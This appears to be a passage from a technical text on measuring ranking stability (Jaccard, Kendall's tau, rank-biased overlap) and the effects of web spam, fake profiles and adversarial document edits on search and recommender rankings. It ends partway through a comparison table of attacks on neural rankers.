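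$$TO@K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{I}\left[L'_{u,1} \in L_u@K\right]$$

Here $U$ is the set of users, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if not. Higher values mean more stability, whereas a higher top change means less. With K = 1, top output is 1 minus top change. Zhang and colleagues use K = 50 in their experiments, so an item can jump from rank 50 to rank 1 without lowering the score. The score also doesn't fall if the old first item disappears and the old second item takes its place. The measure is useful for finding items that reach first place from outside the old top K, as a promoted product might.

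### Which results are in the list

Jaccard overlap at K divides the number of items that appear in both top-K lists by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J@K = \frac{|L@K \cap L'@K|}{|L@K \cup L'@K|}$$

Both users in the example keep two of their three items. Each pair of lists contains four different items, so Jaccard is 2/4 = 0.5, although only a third of each list changed. If two lists of length $K$ share $m$ items, Jaccard is $m/(2K-m)$, so replacing one item in a top 10 gives 0.82 and replacing five gives 0.33. The number or share of replaced items is easier to understand and contains the same information for any one pair of lists.

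Jaccard similarity doesn't depend on order, so swapping the first and last results in a top-10 list leaves it at 1. This is an advantage for a first-stage retriever, because the reranker will reorder the candidates anyway. K should then be the number of documents passed to the reranker. Zhang and colleagues say that Jaccard is popular in industry because it takes less computation than measures that use the whole ranking.

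An average Jaccard can also hide how the changes are spread across users. It is 0.82 both when every user has one of ten items replaced and when 18% of users get completely new lists while everyone else's stay the same. An evaluator should therefore report the share of users with large changes as well as the mean.

### The order of the results

Kendall's tau distance compares two orderings of the same items. It counts the discordant pairs, meaning pairs of items whose order is different in the two lists, and divides by the number of pairs. For $n$ items:

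$$KT = \frac{\text{number of discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical orders and 1 for a complete reversal. Two random orders have an average distance of 0.5, so a value near 0.5 means that the new order is about as far from the original as a random order would be. Kendall's tau coefficient, the correlation used earlier to compare rankings of systems, is higher when the orders are more similar. Without ties it equals $1 - 2KT$. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" should specify whether it means the distance or the coefficient.

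Suppose documents A, B, C, D and E are ranked in that order and an edit swaps A and B. One of the ten pairs is now discordant, so the distance is 0.1. Swapping D and E also gives 0.1, although far more users would notice a new first result. Goren and colleagues point out this drawback. They also give less weight to swaps between documents that changed more, because it is more worrying when a tiny edit changes a ranking than when a rewrite does. Each discordant pair counts as $1/(\Delta+1)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the edits to the two documents, measured on the features the ranker uses. A swap with $\Delta = 1$ counts as 0.5, and one with $\Delta = 9$ counts as 0.1. The weighted total is not divided by the number of pairs, so it has no upper limit and tends to be larger for longer lists.

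Location square deviation (LSD) uses the distance each document moves. In its simplest form it is the average squared change in rank, with $r_i$ for document $i$'s rank before the change and $r'_i$ for its rank afterwards:

$$LSD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r'_i - r_i)^2$$

Squaring gives large jumps more weight. If E moves from rank 5 to rank 1 and the other four documents each drop one place, LSD is (16 + 4)/5 = 4. If the new order is C, B, A, E, D instead, LSD is 2, because no document moves more than two places. Kendall's distance is 0.4 in both cases, so LSD is better at detecting a single document that jumps far up a fixed list. LSD also grows quickly with list length. A complete reversal gives $(n^2-1)/3$, which is 8 for five documents and 3,333 for a hundred, so values from lists of different lengths aren't comparable unless the evaluator divides by this maximum.

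Kendall's distance and LSD require both lists to contain the same items, as they do when a reranker orders a fixed set of candidates. Goren and colleagues meet this requirement for edited documents by treating the versions before and after the edit as one item. The top K results from a large collection usually do not meet it. If an evaluator drops the items that appear in only one list, a new spam page at rank 1 has no effect on Kendall's distance, because the remaining pages keep their order. For users u and v, dropping unshared items gives a distance of 0, while placing each missing item at rank 4, just below the list, gives 0.67 for u and 0.5 for v.

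Measuring how much a ranked list changes requires comparing the lists rather than the ranker's scores. Goren and colleagues show that when a ranker scores documents by a weighted sum of their features, an edit can change a document's score by at most the size of the edit times the length of the weight vector. Dividing all the weights by ten makes this limit ten times smaller, but every document keeps its rank and the same edits still cause the same swaps.

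### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete and share only some of their items. At each depth $d$, it takes the share of the first $d$ results that the two lists have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares, with the most weight on small depths:

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|L@d \cap L'@d|}{d}$$

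Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Its parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a user who has looked at one result goes on to the next. Users then look at an average of $1/(1-p)$ results, or ten if $p = 0.9$.

The sum has infinitely many terms, while real lists end. Zhang and colleagues print a version that stops at depth K, and used as it stands it gives misleading values. With K = 3 and $p = 0.9$, two identical lists get

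$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271$$

User u's lists share no items at depth 1, half their items at depth 2 and two-thirds at depth 3, which gives $0.1 \times (0 + 0.45 + 0.54) = 0.099$. User v's first item stays the same, so the value is 0.199. A reader who took 1 as the maximum would conclude that both lists had changed almost completely.

One solution is to divide by the highest possible value, $1 - p^K$, which raises u's score to 0.365 and v's to 0.734. The other is to extrapolate by assuming that the degree of overlap stays the same below the cutoff. This adds $p^K$ times the overlap at depth K, here 0.729 × 2/3 = 0.486, so u gets 0.585 and v gets 0.685. Dividing makes sense if users can see only three recommendations, because ranks that nobody sees shouldn't affect the result. Extrapolation makes sense if the three items are the visible part of a long ranking that the evaluator wants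 to compare as a whole.

Extrapolated RBO is a guess, but its possible error can be bounded. Webber and colleagues calculate a base score, which can only rise as more of the lists become known, and a maximum score, which can only fall. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for both. With these bounds, the RBO of user u's full rankings could be anywhere from 0.267 to 0.828, so three items are far too few to estimate the similarity of the full rankings at $p = 0.9$. With 50 items, the depths beyond the cutoff carry only 0.5% of the weight.

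The choice of $p$ matters as much as the cutoff. If two rankings are identical except that the first two results are swapped, their RBO equals $p$. The settings below come from one experiment, one survey and two software packages, LensKit for recommenders and PyTerrier for search. PyTerrier's default appears in its *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* documentation.

| Source of the setting | p | Average number of results viewed | Weight on depths 1 to 10 | RBO after swapping ranks 1 and 2 |
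|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goren and colleagues | 0.7 | 3.3 | 97% | 0.70 |
| LensKit | 0.85 | 6.7 | 80% | 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 0.90 |
| PyTerrier | 0.99 | 100 | 10% | 0.99 |

So the same swap can look like a serious change or almost none. A published RBO value is hard to interpret without the depth of the lists, the value of $p$, and the method used for the unseen part of the lists.

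Ties can also make a ranking look unstable. When a ranker gives several documents the same score, their order may depend on something arbitrary, such as document numbers, and a change in that order then looks like instability. Webber and colleagues give all tied documents the highest rank in their group. Moffat and colleagues' software instead averages over every possible order of the tied documents, as Corsi and Urbano proposed. In *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) also found that the range of possible RBO values can be much wider when it accounts for ties as well as unseen ranks.

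The next table applies all the measures to users u and v. Kendall's distance and LSD place missing items at rank 4.

| Measure | User u | User v | Identical lists | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top change | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only the first result matters |
| Top output@3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Finding items that reach the top from outside the list |
| Jaccard@3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Candidates for a reranker, or items shown without an order |
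| Kendall's tau distance | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | Reordering of a fixed set |
| Location square deviation | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | Large jumps within a fixed set |
| RBO, divided by its maximum | 0.365 | 0.734 | 1 | Short lists in which the top matters most |
| RBO, extrapolated | 0.585 | 0.685 | 1 | The visible part of a long ranking |

Jaccard is the only measure in the table that gives both users the same value. The others give them different values because only u has a new first item.

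### How much changes without an attack

To interpret these values for a recommender, the evaluator needs to know how much the lists change when developers retrain the model on the same data. Training involves randomness, so two models trained on identical data can have nearly the same NDCG and still recommend different items, especially if many items have almost equal predicted scores.

To measure this baseline, an evaluator can train the recommender five times on clean data and average the similarity of the lists over the ten pairs of models. Training it five more times on attacked data gives 25 mixed pairs, each with one clean and one attacked model. If Jaccard@10 averages 0.60 between clean models and 0.55 across the mixed pairs, the attack has lowered the similarity by 0.05. Someone who trained only one model of each type would see 0.55 and might blame the attack for the whole difference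 from 1. The 25 mixed pairs aren't independent because they come from the same ten models, so a confidence interval should reflect the variation between models.

Even with the same random seed, a model trained with fake users can differ from one trained without them for reasons unrelated to what the fake users rated. Adding users changes the number of training examples and often their order. A better control adds the same number of ordinary users, or of fake users with random ratings.

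Some published values are hard to interpret because this baseline is missing. In Zhang and colleagues' fake-profile test, the SASRec model had a top output@50 of 61%, meaning that for the other 39% of users, the new first item had not been in the old top 50. Without the same figure for retraining on clean data, readers cannot tell how many of those changes the attack caused.

The effect of very small changes to the data, whether random or deliberately chosen, also has to exceed that of retraining alone. Oh and colleagues studied how users' recommendations change when a few interactions of other, unrelated users change. They call this effect rank list sensitivity and found that such minor changes could drastically alter the lists. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study measured the effect with both RBO and Jaccard. Oh and colleagues also developed CASPER, a method that looks for small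 changes whose effects spread through the data and make the lists less stable than random changes do.

For a search engine with a fixed model, the baseline is usually no change, because the same query and documents produce the same ranking. Exceptions include tied scores and approximate vector search, which may return slightly different candidates after the operator rebuilds the index.

With a baseline, an evaluator can make a testable claim about list stability. For example, the claim could be that the average Jaccard@10 between clean and attacked models is at most 0.05 lower than the average between two clean models. The threshold δ, here 0.05, then applies only to the change that retraining doesn't explain.

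### When a stable list is the wrong aim

If developers never retrain a recommender, it is perfectly stable against fake users because their ratings never reach the model, but it also never learns about new films or new tastes.

Goren and colleagues give two reasons for wanting stable rankings. Users may distrust a search engine whose results change quickly for no visible reason, and documents with similar content tend to be relevant to the same queries, so a slightly edited page should keep roughly the same score. Both arguments apply to small edits. But if someone replaces a useful article with advertising, a good ranker should move it down, and a stability measure would count that as a fault. The second argument is also weaker for small but important edits, such as a changed dose in a medical article.

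List comparisons also count any change from the clean list as a loss, even when the new list is better. User u's new list is better than the old one and user v's is worse, but Jaccard is 0.5 for both. A defense against fake profiles can likewise score worse for changing lists for good reasons. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a method that detects fake users cut the promoted items' score in the recommendations by more than half, but top output fell from 71% to 65%.

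An evaluator can tell whether a change was good by comparing the items that entered the list with those that left. For user u, the recommender replaced item 9, which u would not have liked, with item 7, which u would. If the items have no labels, assessors can judge a random sample of the replacements without seeing which item came from which list. Judging a few hundred pairs costs much less than labeling a whole test collection, and it shows how often the new item was better, worse or about as good.

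## Measuring the effect of web spam on search results

Ranked lists change constantly because authors update their pages and developers retrain their models, but spammers change them on purpose. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) sorts spamdexing methods by what the spammer manipulates: the text of a page, the links to it, or the version of it received by the crawler, the program that fetches pages for the search engine's index.

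Text spam exploits rankers such as BM25 that score a page by the query words it contains. Spammers repeat a word to raise a page's score for queries containing it, fill pages with unrelated words to match more queries, or copy and rephrase other people's pages.

Link spam works because search engines treat a link as a sign that the page it points to is important. They also use the words in the link to match the page to queries. In 2006, Google returned pages about George W. Bush for the query "miserable failure" because many sites had used that phrase to link to them.

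Spammers can also hide text by giving it the same color as the background. Or they can send the crawler one page and visitors another, which is called cloaking. Test collections contain only what a crawler received, so an assessor may label a travel guide as relevant even though people who click on it get an advertisement for pills. To detect cloaking, an evaluator has to fetch the page both as a crawler and as an ordinary browser and compare the two versions.

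### Where permitted optimisation ends

Web authors may try to rank higher, and some of their methods, such as structuring a site well, also help readers. Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into featuring content prominently. This definition depends on purpose, which assessors usually can't see. For example, a site may sell a link as an advertisement if it tags the link as sponsored. Without the tag, the link is spam, although the page looks the same to a reader.

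The definition of spam also changes over time. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025), Google's policy described spam as a kind of web content until March 2025, when the company reworded it to refer to techniques. Google has since expanded the definition to include attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search results.

Measured spam can also depend on where searches come from. Some publishers let outside companies post pages on their sites, mainly so that those pages benefit from the site's good ranking. Google may penalise such pages outside the European Economic Area. Inside it, Google may rank them separately from the main site but doesn't apply the penalty. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google calls a European investigation into its anti-spam policy misguided and points to a German court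 that dismissed a similar claim. Because the policy differs by region, two audits that use Google's definition on the same day could get different results if one searches from Berlin and the other from New York. A study of spam should state which version of the policy it used and where its searches came from.

### Removing spam and scoring the results again

One way to measure the harm from web spam is to remove it from search results and check whether the results improve. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, were the first to do this with relevance labels on a large scale. They used ClueWeb09, a crawl of about a billion web pages from early 2009. Earlier TREC web collections contained little spam; one consisted of government pages.

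In the 2009 TREC results, runs on the roughly 500 million English pages had an average precision@10 of only 0.25, compared with 0.38 on a subset of 50 million. This was puzzling because larger collections usually give higher precision, since they contain more good pages to fill the top ranks. One team used the same search engine and settings on both and scored 0.52 on the subset and 0.16 on the larger collection, though in two different TREC tasks. Another team checked 756 of its top-ten results from the larger collection and found that 81% were spam.

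Cormack and colleagues then built a simple filter that records which four-character sequences occur in a page and adds up a learned weight for each. They trained three versions on different examples. The first used labeled British websites from 2006, and the second used the 756 pages that the team had checked by hand. For the third, they ran 1,000 of the most popular queries of 2008, such as "britney spears", and assumed that all the top results were spam, without labeling any pages. They used pages from a human-edited web directory as the non-spam examples. The final filter averaged the scores of all three versions. Scoring the 500 million pages took an ordinary PC about 48 hours.

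The table shows the effect of removing the pages with the highest spam scores from the TREC runs. These pages made up 70% of the large collection and 50% of the subset.

| Runs | Precision@10 before | Precision@10 after |
|---|---|---|
| Large collection, average of 37 runs | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Best run before filtering | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Worst run before filtering | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Run containing only Wikipedia pages | 0.35 | 0.34 |
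| Subset, average of 34 runs | 0.37 | 0.46 |

After spam filtering, the worst run on the large collection scored higher than the best unfiltered run. Scores before and after filtering were almost uncorrelated (0.09), so the original order of the systems mostly reflected how well each avoided spam. The Wikipedia run is a useful check because it had no spam to remove, and it was the only one of the 37 runs that did not improve.

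Deleting pages also changes a ranking for reasons unrelated to spam, so Cormack and colleagues deleted random pages as a control. Precision barely rose before it fell. They also tested a method that moves suspicious pages down instead of deleting them. To avoid tuning and scoring the method on the same queries, they set its thresholds on 49 queries, scored it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 50. Average precision@30 rose from 0.26 to 0.39, and precision@300 from 0.30 to 0.36.

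Missing relevance judgments were a harder problem. TREC assessors had judged only the first 12 results of each run on the large collection and a sample of the rest, so removing spam brought unjudged pages into the top 10. Counting all of these pages as non-relevant would make the filter look worse than it is, and skipping them could bias the score in either direction. Cormack and colleagues estimated precision from the sampled judgments and reached the same conclusion with three other methods, including these two.

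ClueWeb09 has no spam-free version, so we use the filtered score as an estimate of clean performance. Measured against that score, the loss from spam on the large collection is 0.17, or 40%. Cormack and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, since no filter catches all spam. But they also counted low-quality junk as spam, whatever its author intended, so part of the gain from filtering may come from removing pages that were merely bad. They reply that it does no harm if the filter finds another sign of poor quality. That is a good answer for someone building a search engine, but it doesn't help estimate the damage that spammers do.

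### When a spam page answers the query

A spam label describes the methods used to raise a page's ranking, not the page's relevance. Cormack and colleagues measured how well their filter predicts both spam and non-relevance, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For spam, this is the probability that the filter gives a random spam page a higher spam score than a random non-spam page, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the large collection, the AUC was 0.95 for spam and 0.93 for non-relevance. On the subset, it was 0.94 for spam but only 0.86 for non-relevance.

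Spam and relevance labels differ most for copied pages. In the earlier example, five results have the labels 3, 0, 2, 0 and 1. Suppose a spammer copies the text of the best page, surrounds it with advertisements and gets the copy to rank 1. If assessors judge only the text, the copy also has label 3, and NDCG@5 drops by 1%, from 0.921 to 0.910. If they give it label 0 because it is spam, NDCG@5 drops by 37%, to 0.578.

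Both labels are valid, but a single number can't represent both. An evaluator can label relevance and spam separately, then report NDCG alongside the share of spam in the top 10. Separate labels also show whether a spam filter is removing useful pages. Filters can remove too much. The one trained only on British websites did best when it removed half of the collection, and precision fell when it removed more.

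### Letting authors compete for rank

Removing spam measures the damage from existing pages, but not how page authors would respond to a different ranker. Raifer and colleagues ran the student ranking competition mentioned earlier, which was a way to study this response. Its data are known as the Adversarial Search Collection (ASRC).

Fifty-two students wrote plain-text documents of up to 150 words for 31 queries with a commercial purpose. Five or six students competed on each query, revising their documents over eight rounds and earning bonus points on their course grade for ranking high. A LambdaMART model ranked the documents, with added penalties for copied text and for documents that at least four of five annotators had labeled as spam or keyword stuffing.

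Goren and colleagues used these documents to compare LambdaMART with RankSVM, which scores a document by a weighted sum of its features. For each query, they ranked the documents from one round, then the same students' documents from the next, and measured how much the two rankings differed. They averaged these differences over successive rounds and then over queries.

| Measure | LambdaMART | RankSVM |
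|---|---|---|
| Top change (share of rounds with a new first result) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Kendall's tau distance | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Rank-biased overlap (higher is more stable) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| MAP | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| NDCG@5 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

RankSVM scored significantly better on every stability measure, and the two rankers did not differ significantly in quality. Putting five documents in random order would change the first result 80% of the time, and even RankSVM changed it half that often.

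However, the comparison may favor RankSVM. The students had spent eight rounds learning what moved a document up in a LambdaMART ranking, so their edits may have affected that type of model more. A fairer test would run a separate competition for each ranker. Both models also used a quality score based on the annotators' spam labels, which a real search engine wouldn't have, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of crude spam.

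Goren and colleagues also tested regularisation, a way of training that discourages large weights or complicated models. Their proof limits changes in scores, not in rankings, so they measured the effect on rankings by training RankSVM with 189 regularisation settings. Weaker regularisation produced longer weight vectors, which were associated with less stable rankings. The linear correlation between vector length and Kendall's distance was 0.81, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was 0.33. Both rose when they left out the longest vectors, which their settings had sampled too densely. For LambdaMART, they increased the number of trees and leaves together in 30 steps, and the rank correlation between model size and Kendall's distance was 0.73.

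Making a model more stable did not always reduce its accuracy. On ordinary web pages, smaller LambdaMART models tended to have a higher MAP than larger ones. RankSVM's accuracy peaked at a moderate weight length and fell with stronger regularisation.

Wu and colleagues ran eleven rankers on the same student documents, without varying regularisation. BM25 had the most stable first result and LambdaMART the least, although LambdaMART had been more robust than BM25 to typos in queries. DSSM, which typos hardly affected, came third from last in the document test. A ranker's robustness to changes in queries is therefore poor evidence of its robustness to changes in documents. Stability also did not guarantee quality, since DRMM had the third most stable first result but the lowest MAP.

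Neither experiment shows how much the competition harmed searchers. Annotators judged 1,113 of the 1,279 documents (87%) relevant, so most changes in the top result replaced one relevant document with another, though the share of relevant documents declined over the rounds. A future competition could measure harm directly by reporting how often the first result is relevant in each round, and by including queries for which a misleading document can rank first.

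### Auditing live search engines

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) observed real search engines, where links, site reputation and large companies' countermeasures also affect the rankings. Competitions with 150-word texts leave these out. The researchers collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They did this first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. As a baseline they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that runs BM25 on ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of popular web pages.

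Assessors can't judge millions of results, so the researchers counted affiliate links, which earn the page's author a commission when a reader clicks or buys something. They also classified by hand the sites that appeared most often.

| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Pages identified as product reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
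| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only about 2% of the pages in ClueWeb22 have affiliate links, but the search engines don't necessarily favor such pages, because the queries ask for product reviews, which often contain these links. ChatNoir's low figure doesn't show that BM25 resists spam better than Google, since spammers have no reason to target a research engine and its collection may contain fewer reviews. Good review sites also use affiliate links, and Google's policy permits them under certain conditions, so an affiliate link isn't proof of spam.

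The study also shows how averages can exaggerate a relationship. The average number of affiliate links at each rank had a correlation of −0.99 with rank, so results nearer the top had more links on average. But this correlation was calculated from only 20 averages, each taken over a huge number of pages. Individual pages vary far more, and Bevendorff and colleagues warn against using the pattern to draw conclusions about any one of them.

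The researchers also measured each page's type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Higher-ranked pages were more repetitive by this measure, which the researchers take as a sign of lower quality. But these pages were also longer, and the ratio tends to fall in longer texts because common words recur. Comparing samples of equal length would separate the effect of length from differences in repetitiveness.

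Even the researchers had difficulty deciding which sites were spam. Two of them classified the sites independently and agreed on 76%. In five cases, one rater labeled a site spam and the other labeled it a review farm, a site that produces large numbers of low-effort reviews. They settled disagreements in the site's favor, so their figures probably understate the amount of spam.

The audit covered eleven substantial updates to Google's ranking. Spam sites often vanished after an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped, then gradually rose again before the next update. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the updates help but that the effect is mostly temporary. On Bing, the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page dropped by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had changed its ranking or Google's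 updates had led spammers to take down their pages.

Auditors of a live search engine often can't tell these explanations apart, because the engine and the web change at the same time. Two of Google's updates in August and September 2022 had the largest combined effect, but both fell in the two-month gap between the first and second collections, so the data can't be used to separate their effects. Collecting results more often would help, as would tracking only pages that stay online with the same text. If those pages lose rank together after an update, the cause is much more likely to be a change in how the engine ranks pages than a change in the pages themselves, though new competitors could still have displaced some of them.

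Repeating such an audit may be harder than it sounds. Google forbids automated queries without its permission, and explicitly includes those that check rankings.

### Measuring the gain from fake links

Live audits rarely reveal which links a spammer added. In a controlled test, the evaluator copies a link network, adds fake links to a target page and recalculates the ranking. The evaluator can then measure the page's gain as the change in its score or rank.

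PageRank, the best-known link score, shows how the score changes. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. With $N$ pages, $r_i$ for the score of page $i$, and $out_j$ for the number of links on page $j$:

$$r_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j \text{ links to } i}\frac{r_j}{out_j}$$

The constant $d$ is usually 0.85, so a page with no incoming links has a score of $0.15/N$. If its only link goes to the target, it passes on 85% of that, or $0.1275/N$. The average score is about $1/N$, so 100 such pages add about 12.75 times the average score to the target. That would greatly improve the rank of an obscure page but might not change the rank of a famous one, so a test should report ranks as well as scores.

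In *Identifying Influential Spreaders by Weighted LeaderRank*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2013) measured how much fake followers changed users' ranks on three social networks, where following someone works like linking to a page. They took each of the top 100 users in turn, added 20, 50 or 100 fake followers, and compared the user's rank before and after. The algorithms they tested included LeaderRank, a variant of PageRank that gives every account the same base score, even fake ones. Their own version gives a higher base score to accounts that already have many followers. The fake followers changed users' ranks much less under this version. It was also better at its main task of finding influential users, since information in simulations spread further from the users it ranked highest.

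This test included only users who were already near the top, so it is weak evidence about the typical spammer. A user at rank 5 can rise by at most four places, however weak the algorithm is. A test for web search should start with target pages far down the list and measure how many reach the top 10 for a real query. It should also use the complete ranker, because a search engine combines links with text, and a page with many links may still not match the query.

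### Machine-written pages and AI-written answers

Language models make it easy to produce text spam in large quantities. Google counts mass-produced pages as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings and they offer users little, whether a person or a program wrote them. A detector of machine-written text therefore can't replace a spam label. Bevendorff and colleagues expected generative AI to make spam even harder to distinguish from harmless content. Their measure of word variety may also become less useful, because a model can produce varied text that has no value to readers.

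An evaluator can measure how machine-written pages affect rankings by adding them to a fixed collection. If they make up 5% of the candidates for a query but 20% of its top 10, they appear there four times as often as they would if the ranking were random. They may deserve those positions if they answer the query better, so assessors need to judge the pages without knowing who wrote them. The evaluator should also add the same number of human-written pages as a control, because any new page can push others down.

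Many search engines now write an answer and cite the pages it draws on. Trying to get a page into such answers is called generative engine optimisation. Rank is less useful here because the user reads one text instead of a list. The simplest measure of a source's visibility is the share of answers that cite it. A finer one is its share of the words in an answer:

$$V_s = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, n_j\, c_{js}}{\sum_j w_j\, n_j}$$

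Here $n_j$ is the number of words in sentence $j$ and $c_{js}$ is source $s$'s share of the citations in that sentence. The weight $w_j$ can be 1 for every sentence or decrease so that earlier sentences count more. Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first has 20 words and cites source A, the second has 30 words and cites B, the third has 30 words and cites B and C, and the last has 20 words and no citation. The right-hand column uses the same discount as NDCG.

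| Source | Share of words | Share weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 32% |
| B | 45% | 42% |
| C | 15% | 12% |
| No source | 20% | 14% |

Source A's visibility depends heavily on the weighting, so a study should choose the weights before the test and report the unweighted share too.

To test an edit, the evaluator gives the model the same question and pages twice, once with the original target page and once with the edited one. As with retrained recommenders, each version needs several runs, because models can give different answers to identical input.

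This design leaves out retrieval. Suppose an edit raises a page's average share of the answer from 20% to 30% when the model receives the page, but the search engine now retrieves the page for only 30% of queries instead of 50%. Its average visibility over all queries falls from 10% to 9%, although the test on fixed pages shows a 50% gain. The test also changes only one page. If every competitor made the same edit, they couldn't all gain, because their shares can't add up to more than 100%.

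To measure harm, assessors have to check whether the answers became less accurate, or recommended the target's product more often, after the edit, as well as how visible the page was. A page gets a high visibility share when an answer cites it to warn against it, but no share when an answer repeats its false claim without citing it.

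## Measuring attacks on neural rankers

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, moved a passage about employee tax forms from rank 72 to rank 4 by adding a single sentence. The query was "learn how to fill out income tax return", and the ranker was a neural reranker. An attack like this needs no fake links and no extra pages. An evaluator can test for it offline, on a fixed collection:

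1. Choose test queries, rank the documents for each one and record the clean NDCG or MRR.
2. For each query, choose one or more targets, usually documents that rank low and don't answer the query.
3. Alter one target within the budget, for example by replacing ten words or adding one sentence.
4. Put the altered version in place of the original and run the whole search again, including the first stage.
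5. Record the target's new rank and the new NDCG or MRR, then restore the original before altering the next target.

Restoring the original matters because two altered documents in the same list compete with each other, and only one of them can be first.

The target document's new rank measures the attacker's gain, and the drop in NDCG or MRR measures the users' loss. These need separate scores because an attack that raises a document from rank 60 to rank 12 helps the attacker but changes nothing in the top 10.

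### What counts as a success

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but they define that goal differently. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) counts any rise as a success, even from rank 40 to rank 39. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) counts most of its altered passages as successes only if they reach rank 1. Another common goal is a place in the top K, which papers usually report separately as the top-K rate.

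With $r_i$ for a target's rank before the attack, $r'_i$ for its rank afterwards and $N$ for the number of attempts:

$$ASR_{\text{rise}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[r'_i < r_i] \qquad \text{Top-}K\text{ rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[r'_i \le K] \qquad \text{Boost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - r'_i)$$

Suppose an attack on four targets has these results:

| Target | Rank before | Rank after | Places gained | Gain as a share of starting rank |
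|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80% |
| B | 40 | 41 | −1 | −2.5% |
| C | 90 | 8 | 82 | 91% |
| D | 15 | 9 | 6 | 40% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 75% if any rise in rank counts as success, 50% if the target has to reach the top 10, and 0% if it has to reach rank 1. The average boost is 33.75 places.

Target C accounts for 82 of the 135 places gained, so the average boost mostly reflects one document. Boost also weights all places equally. A rise from rank 90 to rank 50 counts four times as much as a rise from rank 11 to rank 1, although far more users would notice the second.

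A normalised rank shift is meant to correct for the starting position. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) divides the number of places a document gains by its starting rank, which gives an average of 52% for the four targets. If the retriever no longer returns the altered document, the paper sets the shift to 0. An edit that makes the document disappear therefore scores better than one that moves it down from rank 40 to 41. For this reason, readers also need the share of altered documents that the retriever returns, which the paper reports.

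*BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) uses the same abbreviation, NRS, for a different quantity, the size of the move divided by the largest possible move. A document at rank 10 in a list of 100, for example, can fall by at most 90 places. The printed formula always divides by the length of the list minus the starting rank, which is right for attacks that push a document down. For target A's 48-place rise, it would give 48/40, or 120%, while dividing by the 59 places above the target gives 81%. The formula also ignores direction, so a move in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the intended direction.

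Even the top-K rate has more than one definition. Targets B and D were in the top 50 before the attack. Bigdeli and colleagues' definition counts every target that ends up in the top K, so the top-50 rate would be 100%. *EMPRA* (2024) counts only targets that started outside the top K, here A and C. The rate is then 50% if the evaluator divides by all four targets, and 100% if the evaluator divides by just A and C.

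Attackers may also want one document to rise for many related queries. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the document rises for at least a chosen share of a group of queries. If the document rises for three out of five queries, the attack succeeds when the required share is 60% but fails when it is 80%.

To measure the users' loss, the evaluator compares NDCG or MRR on the clean and attacked rankings. Suppose all ten results in the top 10 are equally relevant. An irrelevant document that enters at rank 8, like target C, lowers NDCG@10 from 1 to 0.93 and leaves reciprocal rank at 1. At rank 1, it would lower NDCG@10 to 0.78 and reciprocal rank to 0.5. An attack can therefore have a high ASR and a large boost without changing MRR.

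### Easy and hard targets

A target's starting rank affects all of these measures. *One Word is Enough* (2026) therefore reports success separately for targets that start at ranks 11–20, 21–30 and so on, and leaves out the top 10. For each query, Bigdeli and colleagues rerank the 1,000 documents that BM25 returns, then pick five "easy" targets spread over ranks 51 to 100 and five "hard" ones at ranks 996 to 1,000.

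The CRAFT paper compares its attack program with several earlier attacks. The attack in *PRADA* (2022) replaces words with synonyms, the one in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* adds a few words, and *EMPRA* and CRAFT add sentences. The table shows results for 200 queries from MS MARCO, where the attack success rate (ASR) counts any rise in the target document's rank as a success.

| Attack | Easy: ASR | Easy: top-10 rate | Easy: boost | Hard: ASR | Hard: top-10 rate | Hard: boost |
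|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
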